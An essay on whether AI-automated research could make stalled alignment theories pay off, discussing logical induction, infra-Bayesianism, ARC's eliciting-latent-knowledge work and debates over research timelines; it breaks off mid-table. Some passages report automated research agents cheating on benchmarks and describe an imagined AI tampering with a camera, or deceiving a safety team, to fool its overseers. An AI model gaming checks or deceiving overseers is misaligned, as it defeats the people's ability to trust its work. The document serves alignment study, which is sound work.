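# Could AI-automated research make stalled alignment ideas pay off quickly?

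## What is a stalled alignment idea, and why do some ideas take so long to pay off?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical alignment research, describes the goal as training models to be helpful and honest, because powerful models that tried to manipulate and deceive people could do serious harm. Most alignment research is experimental, meaning that researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour and adjust the training. A smaller part is conceptual or mathematical, and some of it has gone years without changing how anyone builds an AI system. AI systems can now prove theorems, write code and run experiments, so they might be fairly quick to finish work that people left unfinished.

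An *agenda* is a research programme with its own question, methods and account of how it would make AI safer. Its *payoff* is a result that changes how developers build, test or govern real AI systems, or that settles whether the approach can work. A proof that an approach must fail is therefore also a payoff, since it frees people to work on something else. The *payoff lag* is the time between the first statement of an idea and its payoff. Its length depends heavily on the starting date chosen. The problem behind logical induction, described below, goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, while the idea dates from 2016.

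A *stalled* or dormant idea is one that nobody has refuted but that has stopped producing visible progress or lost most of its researchers. Stalling is a matter of degree, since researchers may prove new theorems every year and still be no nearer to a payoff.

### The stages an idea passes through

An idea in alignment usually has to get through six stages.

1. Informal concern: someone describes, in ordinary words, a way in which an AI system could go wrong.
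2. Precise statement: someone turns the concern into a mathematical definition or a measurable test. Researchers call this step formalization.
3. Proof or algorithm: someone shows that a solution exists, or writes down a procedure that would provide one.
4. Toy system: someone builds the procedure into a program small enough to understand completely.
5. Real model: someone tries it on an AI system of the kind that people actually use.
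6. Adoption: developers, testers or regulators make it part of their routine.

The stages don't always happen in the order listed. Researchers may learn from a toy system that a definition is bad and return to formalization, and they sometimes run experiments before they have the central definition. The stages also require different resources. A proof may need one good mathematician and a year of uninterrupted work, whereas a test on a real model needs engineers and computing power, and adoption needs a company willing to change its practice.

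### Logical induction

Probability theory gives rules for learning from observation, but it works badly for facts that follow from what one already knows and that one has not had time to work out, such as the 87,653rd digit of π. One of its laws is that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose that digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a mathematical truth follows logically from any statement, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to such claims. MIRI was a centre of agent foundations, theoretical work on what it means for a system to reason, decide, hold goals and trust its successors.

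Their answer treats beliefs as market prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Under the logical induction criterion, no trader that computes its trades efficiently and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits. The algorithm meets this criterion by combining all such traders into one weighted pool, capping each one's losses, and setting prices each day so that the pool gains almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues proved many properties from this criterion alone. The probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and they reflect many mathematical patterns well before anyone could prove the individual cases. The reasoner also comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

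All this was in place in 2016, and logical induction is still well regarded. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. But Garrabrant and colleagues described the algorithm as "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources, it does not choose which questions to work on, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. The last problem is hard to fix, because they proved that no computable formula can give, for every provable sentence and every threshold short of certainty, a day after which the price will stay above that threshold. With such a formula, one could decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a price that is still too low after its deadline. Logicians have long known that no such decision procedure exists, so the limit applies to every logical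 inductor, however well someone builds it. The theorem does not rule out a fast approximation for some narrower class of claims. Logical induction slowed at roughly this point, with its proofs complete and no practical version of the algorithm.

### Infra-Bayesianism

A standard Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, and its best guarantees hold only if the truth is on the list. An AI system acting in the real world cannot meet that condition, because the world contains the system itself and other things at least as complicated. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a learner that assumes a coin has a fixed bias, when the coin actually lands in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. However much data the learner has seen, at the end of each long run it gives a probability of about two-thirds to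 the side that just came up, which will not come up at all in the next run.

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI (Filan 2021), and Alex Appel developed an alternative called infra-Bayesianism. In it, a learner's belief is a set of probability distributions, and the learner chooses the policy that does best in the worst case across that set. The first public account is Diffractor's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page dates to 26 August 2020.

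Each member needs a little more than a distribution, though. In the version that Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) use in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a member has a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it gives a payoff function f the value

λ · E[f] + b,

where E[f] is the average of f under μ. The value of a policy is the lowest of these numbers across the set. When an observation rules out some branch of events, the offset preserves the value that the policy would have earned on that branch. Without the offset, a learner could settle on the right plan and then drop it for a worse one as soon as the first evidence came in.

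By 2020 Kosoy and Diffractor had a workable update rule, a counterpart to Bayes' theorem, and a way to represent problems in which the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as its actions. Diffractor also promised plenty of "shovel-ready work" to anyone with the mathematics. Theoretical work continued, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites a journal article by Kosoy from 2025 and a conference paper from 2026. But a working agent took nearly six years. In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues presented what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation, limited to problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In an environment with the kind of uncertainty the theory addresses, the agent lost less reward in the worst case than ordinary learners did. It also found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor has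 already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice.

So infra-Bayesianism slowed between proof and toy system, and a lack of new mathematics does not seem to be the reason. The program keeps the computation manageable by storing only the corner points of the set, a shortcut that rests largely on a result Aryal and colleagues credit to Appel's 2020 work.

### From eliciting latent knowledge to heuristic arguments

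ARC's agenda began with *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, so that people can approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, produces a video that looks just as good. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering. The question is how to train a second component, the reporter, to give honest answers based on that information.

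People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand. In those situations, an honest reporter, which translates the predictor's information, gives the same answers as a reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe. Training on these answers therefore does not favor the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues explored the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it fails, and the breaker kept winning. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be well on the way to a solution or clearly understand why the problem was difficult.

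By November 2022 ARC had turned to what it thought was the underlying mathematical question. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) used the example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If one treats "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as unrelated, one expects about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N, and a known correction raises this by about 30%. The same reasoning would give the same estimate for pairs x and x + 1, but that estimate is wrong because one of the two numbers is always even. Mathematicians routinely make and revise such estimates without a formal account of what they are doing. Christiano and colleagues proposed to supply one with a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess, which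 further arguments can correct. They listed six properties it should have and knew of no program that had them all.

The connection to the diamond is indirect. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes the hope that explanations of this kind, applied to a neural network, could reveal that a reassuring report was produced in an abnormal way. They might also help estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in testing. In an experiment on small language models, a method inspired by the theory estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple random sampling did, but not better than methods that search directly for inputs that trigger the output.

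The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) agenda slowed at the step of stating its ideas precisely. Its researchers say they made their fastest progress in years in 2025, after adopting the narrower goal set out in an *ARC progress update* (2025). But according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet turned the plan for detecting abnormal mechanisms into a well-defined conjecture.

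### Why ideas stall

From the outside, these histories look much the same. The work starts ambitiously, then produces fewer results that outsiders can use, and no developer has changed anything because of it. The causes can be quite different.

One reason alignment ideas stall is a shortage of people. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of alignment agendas, puts ARC's line of work at between one and ten full-time staff. Shortages are worse when an idea is hard to learn. Diffractor warned readers of the infra-Bayesian posts that they would have to absorb "a tower of novel concepts", and the page now sends newcomers to a later introduction by Brittany Gelb. Fourteen co-first authors and a mentor produced the 2026 infra-Bayesian agent through a research programme called SPAR. This fits the view that the agenda lacked people more than insight, although one toy agent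 is thin evidence for it.

A sound idea can also stall because it takes too much computation to run or needs software that nobody has written. Logical induction is an extreme example of the first problem, since its algorithm has to work through an ever-growing list of traders. More money or faster machines help with this kind of problem only up to the limits set by theorems such as the one on convergence rates.

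Other ideas stall because a definition is missing, and until someone supplies it there is nothing to prove or program. Some stall because they concern systems that don't exist yet. In 2021, for example, a researcher could hardly test a method for questioning an AI that can fool every camera and human judge. Critics of agent foundations respond that current language models are agents of a sort and cheap to experiment on, and that we should be suspicious of a theory that explains nothing about them. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't show which theories have that flaw.

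Funding can disappear for reasons unrelated to an idea's merit. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* began as a commission from MIRI and continued at another group, CORAL. A reader cannot tell from the mathematics whether such a move reflects money, staffing or a change of mind about the idea.

A stalled idea may also be wrong. This is seldom proven, because an informal hope rarely makes a claim precise enough to refute. One long comment beneath *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* objected that ARC had put heuristic explanations at the root of its whole plan without results to justify this, and compared it to founding all of physics on cellular automata. An ARC researcher conceded part of the point, replying that the organisation had focused too much on specific lists of desirable properties for estimators. If that is right, ARC spent some of the years that looked like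 a hard search for a definition trying to define the wrong thing.

These causes also reinforce one another. An agenda without a precise statement has few results to show, so funders lose interest and people leave, and the agenda then appears to have stalled for lack of people. A *verdict*, meaning a judgement that an agenda has delivered, has failed or should lose its funding and staff, usually rests on the visible record, which looks nearly the same whatever the cause. Removing one constraint and watching what happens gives better evidence, as when a group of newcomers finally tried to program an infra-Bayesian agent. Extra labour, human or artificial, remedies only some of these causes.

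### Automated research and what Lean checks

In late 2026, *automated research* means research in which AI systems do most of the proving, coding, experimenting or writing. A person may direct every step, or may set a goal and read the result. Many groups have partly automated their research. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano reports that ARC's researchers already use "extensive AI assistance" and that ARC wants to hire someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible. He also expects that conceptual work by AI systems may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, which would leave human attention as the bottleneck.

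Mathematics has a partial defence against work that looks plausible but is wrong: Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. A human or AI author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small core program confirms that each step follows from the definitions and stated assumptions. If the check succeeds, readers don't have to trust the author's reasoning, but they still have to examine what the theorem states. Lean does not check that the formal statement matches the original concern, that the assumptions hold for any real neural network, or that the result is worth having. If someone defined an "honest report" so loosely that every report qualified, Lean would accept a proof that a lying model is honest. ARC's work provides an example of the gap between formal statements and the original concern. Of the six properties that Christiano and colleagues wanted from a heuristic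 estimator in 2022, two are labelled "informal", including the presumption of independence itself. Lean cannot check any estimator against those two until somebody defines exactly when an argument is irrelevant and what counts as a reason to think that two quantities are related.

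## Why would unfinished theory be worth more if AI researchers are coming soon?

Logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and ARC's search for heuristic estimators all look like a poor use of researchers' time to people with short "timelines", meaning those who expect very capable AI within a few years. If they are right, a theory that needs another twenty years of human work will arrive too late to affect anything.

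Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued in a three-paragraph LessWrong post, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, that people may not have to finish a theory themselves. AI researchers could take it over, and they would have more to work with if people had already partly developed it.

### Nesov's premises

The argument has four premises, although Nesov leaves the one about timing mostly unstated.

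1. Timing: AI systems able to do alignment research will arrive, and for a while afterwards people will still decide what those systems work on.
2. Hand-off: people can give these systems an unfinished agenda, so long as someone has written it down clearly enough to start from.
3. Steering: the better people understand an agenda, the further they can direct AI researchers along it, and the better they can choose which agendas deserve the effort.
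4. Dependence: without such agendas, people would have to rely more completely on the AI systems' own judgement about what to study.

If all four hold, partial progress is worth making in the years or months before AI takes over most research, even on a theory that no human team could complete for decades. Nesov thinks this applies above all to agent foundations and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose). Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and AI control (keeping an untrusted model from doing harm) may have uses soon anyway. He adds that his argument does not require any significant chance that powerful AI is far away.

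A commenter called Mis-Understandings said the timing premise requires that people get useful work out of AI researchers "before things fall apart" and that the approaches that suit human researchers also suit AI ones. On that view, a theorist should aim to leave behind a way to verify the approach and some early evidence about whether it can work, which means doing the hard part first. Another commenter, Nikola Jurkovic, concluded that projects that need a lot of engineering should wait until AI has made engineering cheap.

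If AI researchers are coming soon, progress on a stalled idea includes stating its problems precisely enough to hand to them. Infra-Bayesianism already has definitions and theorems, so a person can give an AI system a specific problem from it today. ARC's plan for detecting abnormal mechanisms has no well-defined conjecture, and supplying one would do far more to prepare the plan for AI researchers than writing software for it.

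Some ideas may be too far from completion for early human work on them to matter. Knight Lee asked about reproducing a human mind in software without scanning a brain, which might need so much superhuman work that the early human contribution would be negligible. Nesov's post covers "hopelessly incomplete" agendas but doesn't address this objection. The objection challenges the steering premise in particular, which requires human understanding to still make a noticeable difference to the result.

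### Do human and AI work add or multiply?

The size of that difference depends on how human and AI research combine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel describes two simple models in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, of which people do some and AI does more. In the multiplicative model, people manage AI researchers, and progress is limited by how well people can direct the work and judge the results. Better human understanding then makes all the AI labour more productive.

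Suppose a theorist has two years before AI systems can work on her problem, and in the year after that they will do 100 person-years of research. She can spend her two years studying the theory or doing near-term safety work on existing models, which is worth two person-years immediately. For the multiplicative case, suppose also that she currently understands the theory well enough to put 20% of the AI work to good use, and that two years of study would raise this to 30%.

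| How she spends two years | Additive model | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the theory | 2 + 100 = 102 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Near-term safety work | 100, plus 2 near-term | 0.2 × 100 = 20, plus 2 near-term |

If the additive model is right, her two years of theory save the AI systems about a week, and she should do near-term work instead because it produces the same number of units sooner. If the multiplicative model is right, two years of study add ten units, and she should study unless a unit of near-term work is worth more than five times a unit of theory. Gietelink Oldenziel uses a higher illustrative figure, in which each point of research experience gained today is worth ten at "crunch time", when AI does most of the work.

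The multiplicative model does not always give this answer, though. If two years of study raised the useful share only from 20% to 21%, they would add one unit, and she should go back to near-term work. So the disagreement is about how much a person's extra understanding improves what AI researchers produce, which people could in principle measure.

Economists have modelled similar relationships. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl assume that some research tasks, such as inferring an explanation from sparse data, need human judgement. They conclude that better AI raises productivity more when a larger share of scientists are AI experts. This resembles the multiplicative model, but the expertise in it is skill with AI, whereas Gietelink Oldenziel means knowledge of the research problem. In Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the gain depends on the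 share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. In those terms, the multiplicative model would hold while directing and judging are still human tasks. Once AI does those well too, something like the additive model would replace it, with a tiny human term. One commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post expected the multiplicative period to be short.

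### Does human direction improve AI research?

AI systems were already doing some alignment research by 2026, so the steering premise can be tested. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the most direct test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their AI agents devised ways of training faults such as deception and sycophancy out of small language models, with each attempt scored on benchmarks. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The 30 runs that each started from one of these ideas did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents in the same run five different human ideas didn't help either.

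This counts against the steering premise, but less than it first seems. All the agents in both groups first read a survey of the published literature, so the runs without a human idea still drew on years of human work. When the team removed that survey in a single run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4% with it. Of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% built on one approach from a 2023 paper. Published work therefore strongly influenced what the agents did, as expected under the hand-off premise, but a fresh suggestion from an expert added nothing the team could detect.

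An experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, came out differently. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Nine agents that each received a distinct but vague research direction improved faster, and finished higher, than nine that received none. Without directions, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches. Detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance gave much worse results than the vague directions, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. (That last finding comes from development runs that the team did not repeat at full scale.)

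The benefit in this case seems to come from spreading the agents out, and writing nine vague directions takes little understanding. Wen and colleagues wonder whether research needs taste or only diversity. It is unclear why diversity helped them but not Chen and colleagues. The later study used both a newer model and the shared survey, and either might explain the difference.

Both experiments used problems with a numerical score, so an agent could find out that an idea was bad by trying it. Most stalled theory has no such score. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. One of their examples of a hard-to-supervise task is eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's original problem.

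There is less evidence on research that is harder to measure. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives language models the literature up to 2025, asks for research proposals, and compares them with what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature cited and 18% at matching the ideas. They could take up a field's tasks and methods, but they rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that people chose. The benchmark measures agreement with human researchers, and an idea that nobody pursued may still be a good one. Still, the results suggest that a theorist who has developed an agenda into a specific approach is supplying something that AI systems don't easily produce on their own.

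People already work this way on at least one idea from the previous section. *What comes with cheap math?* was written by someone who has been directing Claude, using Lean to check the proofs, in a joint project on trust between logical inductors. But nobody seems to have compared how much AI systems achieve on such a problem when directed by an expert and when directed by a newcomer. That comparison would test the steering premise where it matters most.

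### Lost time for near-term safety work

Someone can accept all four premises and still think theory is the wrong thing to work on. Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, granted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better for a future AI researcher than nothing. But working on it takes time away from monitoring existing models, or from governance and coordination. He guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He gave no calculation, so the number is best read as an expression of his scepticism.

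The objection to moving from "this would help" to "this deserves priority" still holds. Nesov shows that unfinished theory keeps some value when time is short, but he does not compare that value with anything else.

The size of the discount also depends on how sure one is about timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends considering both the probability of each scenario and the impact one could have in it. Suppose theory is worth 1 if timelines are long and 0.1 if they are short. Someone who gives each an even chance should value it at 0.55, so the discount is less than a factor of two. Someone who is 90% sure of short timelines should value it at 0.19. Davidmanheim, who strongly agreed with Nesov, similarly complained that people treat their most likely scenario as certain and so undervalue research that would be useful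 in the others. This is a reasonable defence of funding some theory, but it relies on giving weight to long timelines, which Nesov had said he did not need to do.

A mathematician who leaves decision theory may not be much good at building monitoring tools. If so, near-term safety loses less when the mathematician spends an hour on theory than when a specialist does. The objection therefore applies more to a new researcher choosing a field, or a funder deciding whom to hire, than to someone who has already spent ten years on the theory.

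### Giving AI researchers a bad idea

Charbel-Raphaël also asked how anyone knows that current agent foundations research is heading in the right direction. If it isn't, handing it to AI researchers could entrench the mistake. He suggested that it might be better to pass on less guidance but of higher quality, perhaps about methods and verification. In the same discussion, ChristianKl wrote that the key is still to tell good ideas from bad ones.

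Another objection to the steering premise is that if understanding makes AI labour more productive, misunderstanding can make it counterproductive. One commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post called language models a "competence multiplier" and said that some people's competence is negative.

The experiments suggest that a bad starting idea does little harm when a score is available. On three of the seven faults for which people proposed ideas, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. Yet the runs that Chen and colleagues started from human ideas did about as well overall as the others, presumably because the agents could drop an idea after giving it a fair try. Trying an idea was also cheap, at about $4 an hour for an agent against $150 for a researcher. Agents can get stuck on the usual methods in the literature, but the team partly fixed this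 by accepting only methods that another model rated as sufficiently novel. On the two faults where they tried this, the new methods matched or beat the usual ones on the scored benchmarks, but in open-ended audits the new methods did much better on one fault and worse on the other.

The danger is greater for a theory without a score. An AI system told to satisfy ARC's list of desirable properties for estimators would have pursued a doubtful target faster than people did, and each theorem would have looked like progress. This objection still applies to most of the ideas described so far.

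Unfinished theory may be more useful to AI researchers if it includes counterexamples to failed approaches. An AI researcher who starts from the builder-and-breaker game in *Eliciting latent knowledge* knows which approaches have failed and can test a new proposal against the same cases. A document that presents one favoured framework without counterexamples does much less to help the researcher avoid repeating past mistakes.

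### Motivated reasoning

People who have spent years on slow theoretical work have an obvious interest in believing that short timelines don't make it pointless. Charbel-Raphaël made this point politely in a comment, and another commenter, Haiku, called the argument "just cope".

The people best placed to judge the steering premise are those who know an agenda well enough to say how much more study would help, and they have usually built their careers on it. That is a reason to distrust their judgment, though not a reason to think any of the four premises false. Researchers in rival areas have their own interests, so their scepticism deserves the same distrust.

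However, Nesov says that *any* research changes the mix of directions available to AI researchers, which is as true of a hopeless theory as of a promising one. This should worry funders, because defenders of every unfinished agenda can use the same argument, so it doesn't help funders choose between them. Each agenda needs a separate case, for instance that it now has a precise problem it lacked two years ago. The suspicion of motivated reasoning seems fair for theorists who can't make that case.

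### Relying on AI researchers that may not be trustworthy

Several people who replied to Nesov challenged the timing premise. Kajus called it a big "if" whether people could trust the future AI researcher to be aligned with helping them. Haiku thought that the AI that people want to use would be misaligned, and that AI was becoming harder to correct as it grew more powerful. Kabir Kumar objected that the argument assumes powerful AI will have little agency of its own. TAG answered that this was possible, since current AI had little.

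TAG's answer no longer works, because the systems that Chen and colleagues used chose their own methods, trained models and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. But Nesov's argument can still hold without it. The argument requires AI that pursues the problem people give it, and an agent with plenty of initiative can do that.

Automated researchers may cheat. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. None of the 39 became a method they reported, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Wen and colleagues' agents found ways to cheat that no one on the team had predicted. Theory is partly protected because Lean can check the proofs.

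Distrust of AI is also partly a reason to do more theory now, because a person who understands an agenda well has to take less on trust. This argument fails if the AI systems are both capable and actively deceptive, but in that case most other plans that use AI labour for safety fail too. Distrust is therefore still an objection, but it favours near-term research over theory only if that research is what would make the AI trustworthy.

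### Would better oversight help more?

One commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post argued for that kind of near-term research. Someone who wants AI to solve a favourite problem can study the problem, so that they can guide the AI as a supervisor guides a graduate student. Or they can work on *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for checking AI systems whose work is hard to judge directly, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, formal verification, or having models debate one another. The commenter expected better oversight to help the favourite problem more than studying it would, because people could use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe, and to help with everyone else's problems too.

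In the earlier example, suppose that two years of oversight work let people safely double the supply of AI research, from 100 units to 200. The theorist's yield without further study becomes 0.2 × 200 = 40, compared with 30 if she had studied instead. If ten other agendas use the same systems, their yields double too. The multiplicative model is therefore not by itself a reason to favor theory. The activity that raises its own factor by the larger percentage does more, and in these invented numbers that is oversight, with a 100% increase compared with 50% for study.

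Gietelink Oldenziel replied that "the same risk of catastrophe" has no real meaning, because nobody can estimate such risks scientifically and expert guesses range from nearly zero to 99%. He argued that progress on fundamental theory would make the estimates possible. The commenter answered that the relevant question is much narrower, about one model in one deployment, and that it would be enough for a safety team to be equally worried by two plans. That standard is workable for comparing plans, but it depends on the team's judgment, which could be badly wrong about a model that can deceive the team.

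In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith gives another reason to begin with work that is easier to check. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate than experimental research, but AI labour on experiments can improve evaluation methods, which then makes it safer to automate conceptual research.

The oversight reply weakens the claim that theory should come first, but not the steering premise. Monitoring can reveal sabotage by a model, but judging whether a definition fits the original concern still takes somebody who understands that concern. Oversight and theory also make each other more valuable. If 200 units of AI work were available instead of 100, the theorist's two years of study would add 20 units instead of 10.

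The same commenter proposed that people now work on three kinds of problems. The first kind, which includes oversight, stands in the way of using AI safely and productively for research. AI will struggle to speed up the second kind, such as very conceptual questions and policy. The third kind is also hard to speed up now, but a few years of work could make it easy, and the commenter's example was ARC's theoretical research. For a stalled theory of the third kind, the valuable human work is finding the definitions and conjectures that would let AI systems do the rest.

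## How much of the delay can AI remove?

Finding definitions and conjectures is only part of the work left on a stalled theory. How soon the theory could pay off depends on how large that part is and how much faster AI systems can do the rest.

### Four kinds of research work

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), David Africa forecasts how quickly AI will take over each kind of alignment research. He expects AI to take over a task quickly if the task is well specified, people can easily check the result, feedback is fast, training data is plentiful, and the task doesn't draw on many fields at once. These conditions tend to occur together, so he sorts research into four categories.

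| Kind of work | Example in alignment | Africa's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model; proving a lemma when the strategy is clear | AI does nearly all of it, for most tasks, within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Finding a new proof strategy; designing a test for a particular fault | AI handles week-long machine learning tasks by mid-2027, but not a whole research cycle; theory probably comes later |
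| Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" (roughly, a model hiding its real goals) precisely enough to test for it | A gain of "something like 2x", with no sudden jump within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding which agenda deserves the field's effort | AI helps at the margins and takes this over last |

The mid-2027 date comes from extrapolating the length of tasks that models can complete. Africa assumed this length was about 14.5 hours and doubled every 129 days. If it doubled every 90 days instead, he thought researchers would be managing mostly or entirely AI systems by mid-2027.

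These categories fit the stages an idea passes through fairly well. Stating the idea precisely is formalization. Proving a result counts as specified execution if the strategy is known and as open-ended work if it isn't. Building a toy system is mostly specified execution, and so is much of the testing on real models. Adoption by a company fits none of the categories.

Africa thinks formalization is the bottleneck for most of his team's agendas. In three of the five, researchers explicitly reported that they hadn't found the right precise questions. An AI system can propose twenty definitions, but in his view a person still has to judge which one captures the concern. He calls the quantitative evidence on this "thin" and knows of no good benchmark for the skill, so the factor of two is an informed guess.

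### Proofs came sooner than expected

Africa expected well-scoped mathematics and theory to trail experimental machine learning by roughly 6 to 12 months. The best models solved about half the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, and scored about the same on a software engineering test. He concluded that well-scoped theory was roughly as hard for AI as open-ended engineering, and that theory-heavy projects would need human researchers for longer. But in his own figures, the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 10% to 37.5% in a few months.

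Progress outpaced the forecast within seven months. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, which took a model about three hours of computing each on average (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026, *On mass-produced math*). On 20 November an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Proof now looks like one of the fastest parts of research to automate, even when nobody knows the strategy beforehand.

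These results don't contradict the forecast for formalization, which runs until September 2027, because famous open problems come with the formalization mostly done. Where it isn't done, someone has to do it first. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some worded ambiguously. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who collected them on a website, had to work out the most sensible version of each unclear one. Formal statements also need checking against the originals. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the problems.

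Stating an Erdős problem precisely is a modest job for one expert, but alignment problems are often much further from a precise statement. A working mathematician commenting on the post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* found many problems in agent foundations either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable. One example was reasoning about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An agent that is itself a program may need this kind of reasoning, because to compare its options it has to consider what would happen if the program gave an output that it doesn't give. There is no true answer to compare a definition with, so someone has to do philosophical work just to list the properties a good definition should have.

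### Work that cannot be shared out

More AI labour shortens a job only if the work is *parallel*, meaning that workers can divide it and do the pieces at the same time. Work is *serial* if each step has to wait for the one before. Nate Soares of MIRI argues that alignment needs a lot of serial work, and that this work determines how fast the field can progress.

In Soares's simplified example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. With enough researchers, the 900 person-years take five years, but the whole job still takes 25. If human-level AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all the parallel work. Soares was arguing against people who speed up AI development in return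 for some progress on alignment.

Soares thinks theoretical work on minds and optimization belongs in the serial part. He argues that the right concepts often come from someone who spends years rebuilding a subject, as Einstein did with general relativity. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong concepts, until a younger generation learns them well enough to see past them. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however many researchers join. Soares considers the objection that there will be far more researchers once powerful AI is close, and answers that it assumes there is little serial work to do.

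A million copies of an AI system would add researcher-years but, like extra human researchers, would only shorten work that can be done in parallel. An AI system can also think faster than a person, which shortens serial work too. A system that thinks 50 times as fast would get through 25 years of human thinking in six months.

So serial work sets a hard limit only where something other than thought, such as running experiments, takes up the time. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a training run consists partly of computations that wait for earlier ones. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes faster chips or some other technical advance. Large teams of AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work and combine what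 they find, which limits how many can be useful at once. Trammell expects AI systems to coordinate better than people, since copies can start with identical knowledge and share their records. He also expects better tools to raise the limit, but adds that hardly anyone has measured it.

Copies of one model share its biases as well as its knowledge. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. This matters for Soares's point about generations, because starting more copies is a poor substitute for raising a new generation of researchers. A new copy has no career invested in a framework, which ought to help it see past a bad one, but it approaches the subject with the same habits as every other copy. That is probably why Chen and colleagues' agents kept returning to one published approach to sycophancy.

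Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism need only a few small experiments, so training runs hardly limit them. Nearly all their serial time goes to thinking and to people understanding what the AI systems have found. If people must understand each result before choosing the next question, the theory will advance about as fast as they can absorb the results.

### Which stalled ideas suit AI researchers?

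One proposed list of five properties for judging which research problems suit AI systems includes how well the work can be divided.

1. Clear progress. In some fields it is easy to produce impressive results that don't matter much. A couple of years ago, interpretability researchers could explain 40–60% of some behaviour of a model and appear to be doing well, although what they cared about might only show up at 99% or beyond.
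2. Divisibility. Many agents should be able to make progress without waiting for one another.
3. Short subproblems. AI can help sooner if the work breaks into tasks of hours instead of weeks. Divisible work doesn't always do so: a hundred people can build a hundred datasets at once, and each dataset may still take months.
4. Directness. An agenda that tries to solve a harder problem than safety requires will take longer to pay off.
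5. Legibility to AI companies, which will probably direct most of the AI labour.

Logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and ARC's search for heuristic estimators differ a lot on these properties. The ratings below are rough judgements of each idea's state in late 2026.

| Property | Logical induction | Infra-Bayesianism | ARC's heuristic estimators |
|---|---|---|---|
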